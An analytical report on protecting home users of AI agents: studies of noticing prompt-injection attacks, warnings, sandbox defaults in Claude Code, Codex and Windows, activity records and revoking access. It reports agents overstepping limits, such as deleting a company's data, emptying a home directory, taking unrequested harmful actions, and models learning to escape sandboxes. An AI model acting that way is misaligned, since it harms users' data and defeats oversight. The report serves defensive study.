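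A fairer comparison is with the 85 participants (28%) whom Li and colleagues count as having perceived an attack, presumably at least once. Even by this comparison, many participants were overconfident. Confidence also had no apparent connection with noticing attacks, since confident participants noticed 8.0% of them and less confident participants noticed 8.9%.

Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others, 6.8% against 9.6% in the basic version. When the task was to find a software library, they noticed none, while the others noticed 8.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the result and trust the process that produced it. This is plausible, but they report no significance test for these differences, and a gap of about three percentage points could easily be chance in a group this size. The results give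 little reason to think that expertise protects people, but they don't establish that it makes people worse at noticing attacks.

Stronger warnings helped. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its method, but its results list 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 with each of the other two warnings.

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each of the agent's replies | 20.0% |
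| Alert that stopped the work when the agent's output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Participants who saw the alert also correctly identified more attacks, apparently 17.2% compared with 2.7%. The alert worked best when the result was easy to check. It raised the share of attacks that participants perceived from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. With 60 people divided among three sets of tasks, each of the alert figures is probably based on about 20 people.

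Participants missed three-quarters of the attacks even when an alert interrupted their work. People using an ordinary product would probably miss more, because over months with a real agent they might learn to ignore false alarms. Participants had little chance to learn this, since every task in the experiment contained an attack.

Warnings could also make people feel safer than they were. Many participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack reported greater trust in AI afterward. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

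Noticing an attack seemed to have the opposite effect. In the groups with reminders and alerts, over 90% of those who noticed one said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues therefore recommend simulated attacks as training. But people may not keep resolutions made at the end of an experiment, and those who noticed attacks already trusted AI less and had more bad experiences with it.

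The experiment measured whether participants noticed deception while working with simulated mailboxes and documents. The researchers did not ask what an agent could reach on the participants' own computers. Someone who caught all three attacks might still overlook the accounts logged in on their laptop.

### Watching an agent work

Users might instead learn what an agent can reach by following its progress on the screen. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people using an agent for the first time. Each person spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, and thought aloud while a commercial agent (Manus or OpenAI's Operator) did the work.

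Most participants were impressed, and participants generally rated the agents easy to use. They had more trouble understanding what the agents were doing. Manus reported its steps much faster than people could read them, using phrases such as "clicking element". One participant couldn't tell whether this was jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong. Some people ignored the reports because they only wanted the result. Others wanted to follow the work but couldn't find the important steps among so many minor ones.

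The agents also used tools that participants didn't know. One participant saw an agent writing web code to make slides, couldn't judge whether this was sensible, and lost confidence in the result.

Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many of those using Operator didn't realize it was an error. Operator often froze without showing an error message, and people blamed the website, themselves or the security settings on their own computer. Some may not have realized that the agent was running on a remote computer.

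Because Operator worked remotely, it repeatedly asked people making slides to sign in to Google Slides. Participants found this confusing, but a sign-in request at least prompts users to consider whether the agent should have access to the account. One participant said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information." Users may never consider the agent's access when it runs in their everyday browser, because they are already logged in.

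This was a study of usability rather than security, and people who use agents every day would probably understand the reports better. But the participants had chosen familiar subjects and watched closely for an hour, while someone who leaves an agent running in the background sees much less.

### What prompts are good for

A prompt can prevent a mistake that would happen too fast to interrupt, because the agent has to wait for an answer. Some people use that opportunity well. In the laboratory study by Felt and colleagues, a fifth of the participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of requests for individual actions. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently willing to say no when asked about the work as a whole.

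Automated review also makes mistakes that a person might catch. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated review blocked 937 commands but allowed six that the testers refused. It did less well on a harder test, which Anthropic reported in March, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The company wrote that the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

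Most users, however, do not review actions carefully. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work, so the type of review may not explain the whole difference.

Prompts also assign responsibility. If a company requires an engineer to approve changes to a live service, it knows whom to ask when something breaks, and the engineer has a reason to look closely. At home, a record of the user's approval may mainly help the agent's maker argue that the user accepted the risk. That argument is weak if the prompt showed only a command the user could not realistically assess.

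Prompts are most useful for the few actions whose consequences a user can recognize, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting a named folder. A sandbox can block many other actions without asking. Users would then have fewer routine requests to approve, and less reason to approve the important ones without reading them.

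## Limiting what an agent can reach and showing what it did

A sandbox can block a harmful action even if the user would have approved it without reading it, so a user who misjudges what the agent could damage may still lose little. A record of the agent's actions can correct that misjudgment, but it doesn't change what the agent can access.

Isolation still depends partly on what the user knows, because whoever sets up a sandbox has to decide which files and accounts to share with the agent. Someone who has forgotten how many accounts their browser is logged in to may share the browser without considering how much access that gives the agent.

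### Four ways to isolate an agent

Desktop systems attach permissions to user accounts, so running an agent under its own account can limit what it reaches. The agent can't normally open the user's private documents, browser data or SSH keys. It can still use the network, any folder open to every account, and programs installed for everyone. If it opens a browser, the browser starts without the user's logins. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes this arrangement for Copilot Actions, an experimental Windows agent. A separate account also lets the computer record which actions were the agent's.

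A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, a comparison of ways to isolate Claude Code, rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. If an agent wipes the virtual machine's disk, it destroys only what was on that disk, and the user can start a new virtual machine. But if the user shares a folder with the virtual machine and allows changes, the agent can delete everything in that folder. The agent may also reach other devices on the home network, such as a backup drive.

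A sandbox on the user's computer typically limits which folders a program may change and which websites it may contact. It starts faster and needs less memory than a virtual machine, but is usually easier to break out of. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) mentions research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and describes plans for small, fast virtual machines for riskier work.

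These three measures protect the computer, but they don't limit what an agent can do online with a login it already has. Suppose someone sets up a virtual machine and signs in to their everyday browser profile there. Their saved passwords may come with the profile, and the agent can delete their mail as easily as it could on the real computer.

The user can limit that damage by giving the agent its own online accounts, with tokens that permit only a few actions and soon expire. An assistant with its own mailbox and access to one shared calendar can ruin the calendar, but it can't reset the owner's shopping password. The owner's mailbox can safely be the recovery address for the agent's, but the reverse would give the agent a way into the owner's mailbox. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose data an agent deleted in nine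 seconds.

Some products keep the user's own credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate program holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials to the session. In October 2026, 1Password announced a product that gives personal agents access to accounts without giving them the passwords. These designs make the user's credentials harder to steal, but the agent can still misuse whatever access it gets.

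*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, describes how to decide which abilities to withhold from an agent. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the agent can read private data, read untrusted material, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. For example, an agent that sorts mail could be allowed to write only to approved recipients. This rule doesn't help against accidents, because an agent can delete a folder without sending anything.

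### What current products isolate by default

The table compares the defaults on a personal computer. The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, and those for Codex from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the Windows agent workspace, a separate session in which Copilot Actions and other agents can run.

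| Product | Default | What the agent can reach when isolation is on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Isolation off | Commands can read most of the computer but change only the project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
| Codex | Isolation on | Commands can change only the project and temporary folders, and have no network access |
| Windows agent workspace | Isolation off | With the user's consent, six personal folders, plus anything open to all accounts |

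Claude Code users can easily overestimate what its sandbox does. The sandbox covers the commands Claude runs, but not the add-ons that connect it to other services or its built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. Sandboxed commands can still read stored credentials unless the user has listed those credentials as off limits. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. Anthropic advises users who want everything behind one boundary to run the whole program in a container (a packaged environment with its own files) or a virtual machine. It also warns that isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to the company that runs the model.

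These limits would have helped more in some of the 2026 accidents than in others. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder should have stopped the agent that emptied Sebastien Guillemot's home directory while testing a cleanup script. It would have helped PocketOS less. With Claude Code's sandbox settings, the agent could still have read the forgotten token. The sandbox would have checked the connection to Railway, but a developer whose service runs there may well have already approved that site.

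Codex is stricter about the network. Its recommended settings let the agent edit files in a folder with version control, where the user could undo a mistake, but only read them in a folder without it. Codex also keeps the project's version history read-only, which might have saved the history lost in September's deletion of 48,000 files.

But Codex's limits mainly restrict what it can change. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that it can still read files outside the workspace. Users can also turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company doesn't allow that in its own use of Codex and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar site.

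The Windows agent workspace gives each agent a separate account, which should keep it away from the user's browser data. The agent can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can allow access always, decide each time or refuse, but the choice apparently applies to all six together. Someone who wants help with invoices in Documents would also be sharing their photographs. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

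In October 2026, Microsoft also released Execution Containers, which let developers specify the files and network destinations an agent may use. Windows enforces those limits. Developers can run the whole agent in a container or only the code it generates. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* recommends a coding setup in which the agent's tools can run in containers but the agent itself runs in the user's session. A user who hears that an agent "runs in a container" therefore knows little about its limits without also knowing which parts run there and what the developer allowed.

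### AgentTrace

After interviewing 16 people about OpenClaw, Peng and Li designed AgentTrace, a prototype that shows users what an agent did once a task is over. Its five views contain:

- a timeline of the agent's steps
- the files, credentials, websites and other resources it touched
- the account and permissions it used for each step
- the instruction or material that led to each step
- the changes that remain on the computer

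Peng and Li tested AgentTrace on 12 other people, all of whom had used AI language tools before. Each examined three scenarios. In the first, an agent got a programming project running and changed settings along the way. In the second, it installed a third-party add-on to connect to an online service. In the third, it finished its task but left a program running in the background. Participants saw each scenario both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified log, and the order varied.

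| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With the summary, participants usually understood that the task had succeeded but missed side effects such as the background program. Their cleanup plans were vague, such as "I would uninstall it." With AgentTrace, they more often named specific settings, software and scheduled tasks to check.

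The gains are large, but the test favored AgentTrace. The questions covered the kinds of changes that it lists, and plans scored points for mentioning them, so participants could read many of the answers off the screen. Peng and Li don't establish that the simplified log contained the same information, so AgentTrace may have helped by including more facts rather than by presenting them better. Participants also saw each scenario twice, so they could remember answers from the first viewing. Varying the order balances this effect between the two displays but doesn't remove it.

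The printed statistics are also slightly inconsistent. For the factual questions, the paper gives a p-value of 0.003, but the test statistic implies about 0.01 with 12 people, if it comes from the usual signed-rank test. With either p-value, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Participants' confidence in judging whether the agent had behaved safely rose from 3.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but it is unclear whether that confidence was justified. Every scenario contained risky actions, and the scores measured how many of them participants found without penalizing false alarms, so someone who flagged every action would have received full marks.

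AgentTrace is also a mock-up, and it relies on somebody having already collected a complete and accurate record. Collecting one is hard, because an agent may start programs that do their own work, and a website may record only that the user's account made a request. Reading the record would also take time. The sessions took 30 to 45 minutes for six inspections, or roughly five to seven minutes each. At that rate, a person who gives an agent five tasks a day would spend about half an hour checking them, which could use up much of the time the agent saved.

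AgentTrace shows what an agent touched but not everything it could have touched, which is the larger gap for someone who underestimates their exposure. An agent might complete 50 tasks without opening the mailbox, and someone reading the records could conclude that it has no access to the mailbox. The permissions view may help when it shows the agent acting under the user's own account, but only if the reader knows what that account can reach. A list of reachable accounts, shown before the user grants access, would address the mistake more directly. Hammann and colleagues mapped the linked accounts of 20 people, who were surprised by what they saw, but nobody has tested whether seeing such a map changes what people let an agent do.

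### What a record can do after the damage

A record of what an agent did can help the owner limit further damage, though it can't undo a deletion or a disclosure. If the record shows that the agent sent a token to an unknown website, the owner can cancel the token, perhaps before anyone uses it. The owner can also warn the recipients if the record shows which messages the agent sent.

A record is especially useful for damage that builds up slowly. If an agent creates a mail rule that hides the bank's messages, someone who finds the rule in the record that evening can delete it before it does any harm. A record is more useful if services delay permanent actions, as Railway now does with deletions, because the owner may notice a mistake in time to cancel the action.

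The agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions, or an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked could erase the evidence along with the files. Microsoft lists a log that reveals tampering among its principles for Windows agents. It also wants people to be able to tell an agent's actions from the user's, which is difficult if both use the same account.

Records can also expose sensitive information. OpenAI leaves the export of Codex's activity logs off by default and warns that prompts can contain source code and sensitive data. Anyone who obtained a detailed log of everything an agent read could find secrets in it, so the log has to leave out passwords and tokens and needs a deletion date.

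Users could also learn from records of an agent's actions before they suffer a serious loss. A person who sees that an agent opened a folder of medical letters while looking for an invoice may decide not to share that folder next time. Similarly, people in HAT-Lab who noticed a simulated attack said they would be more careful.

### Ending an agent's access

Uninstalling an agent doesn't remove everything it left behind. Participants in Peng and Li's interviews, including some with technical experience, worried about this. One asked how they would know whether the agent had "left some credential file somewhere". Peng and Li also collected news reports of people paying others to remove OpenClaw.

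Much of what remains is on other companies' systems, where an uninstaller on the laptop normally has no effect.

| What may remain | Where the user can end or reverse it |
|---|---|
| Access tokens | The service that issued them |
| Logged-in sessions | Each service's security page |
| SSH keys | Every server or code host that accepts them |
| Mail rules, recovery addresses and other changed settings | The account concerned |
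| Scheduled tasks and background programs | The computer |
| Transcripts and saved memories | The computer and the agent maker's website |

This list is easier to draw up before the user uninstalls the agent, because the agent's settings usually show which services it was connected to. The user should then stop the agent, cancel its tokens and end the sessions it used. The mailbox is a sensible place to start, since anyone with access to it can reset the passwords of many other accounts.

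Changing a password doesn't reliably cut off an agent's access, because it may leave existing sessions open and often doesn't cancel access tokens. A user who changes a password while the agent can still use the browser may also save the new one where the agent can use it.

How much of this is necessary depends on what happened. Someone who removes an agent that behaved well can reasonably cancel its access and check a few important settings. If the agent followed an attacker's instructions, the owner should assume that the attacker has every credential the agent could read, as the Dutch police advise infostealer victims to do. A reliable record of which credentials the agent opened would shorten that list.

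Isolation also makes it easier to clean up after an agent. A user can delete a virtual machine with everything in it, or close an account that only the agent used. Some data may remain even then. Microsoft acknowledged a fault that left the profiles of agents' accounts on some company computers after the agents had finished.

### The cost and who should bear it

People install agents to work on their real mail and files, so complete isolation would defeat much of the purpose. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it immediately afterward. It concedes that this would make agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Isolation also breaks some software. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic lets the agent retry it outside the sandbox, usually after the user or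 a second model approves.

But isolation can also save effort. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that setting limits in advance lets Claude work more freely, because it doesn't have to ask about each action. A sandbox may be more convenient for someone who would otherwise answer dozens of prompts an hour.

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among AI model developers, companies that offer agents, toolmakers, online services and users. It also notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. Both points are true, but the companies behind the forum sell agents and benefit if others share the responsibility. It makes more sense for the cost of damage to fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply and has the information to do so.

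The agent's maker chooses the default settings, so it can make one decision for all its users. OpenAI has shown that a coding agent can come with its sandbox on and network access off. Anthropic could reply that people will switch off every protection if a sandbox breaks their tools, and that it uses a second model to review actions instead. This is a fair objection to blocking the network for everyone, but a weaker defense of leaving stored credentials readable after a user has turned the sandbox on. On some systems, Claude Code can already give commands a placeholder in place of a credential and insert the real one only in requests to approved sites, but the user has to set this up.

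The operating system's maker is better placed to enforce the limits. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft writes, because an agent may conclude that a forbidden step is the best way to finish its task. Windows can also offer the same protection to every agent, including free ones such as OpenClaw, which already uses Execution Containers on Windows. Developers still have to adopt the containers and choose the limits. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that companies will "soon" be able to manage the containers on their employees' computers. Households, however, have no IT department to do this.

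Only an online service can offer a token that lets its holder add web domains and do nothing else, or list an agent separately from its owner on a security page. Narrower tokens also limit the damage from infostealers and leaked passwords, which gives services a reason to build them even though they may object to paying for the safety of agents they didn't introduce.

Users have to decide which accounts matter to them and which ones a task needs, because nobody else knows. If they understand the choice and still prefer an agent with full access, it is reasonable for them to accept more of the risk. They can't reasonably be expected to discover on their own that a sandbox covers commands but not file tools.

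Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, write that most research on OpenClaw's dangers is too technical for the people who most need help. They offer plain instructions and an add-on that adjusts the security settings automatically. The add-on saves work, but people who may not know what an add-on can do would have to trust another one. It would also be hard to check first. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 submitted add-ons in which more than 80% of those flagged as a risk were flagged by only one of three security scanners. Safer settings in OpenClaw itself would also protect people who never hear of the add-on.
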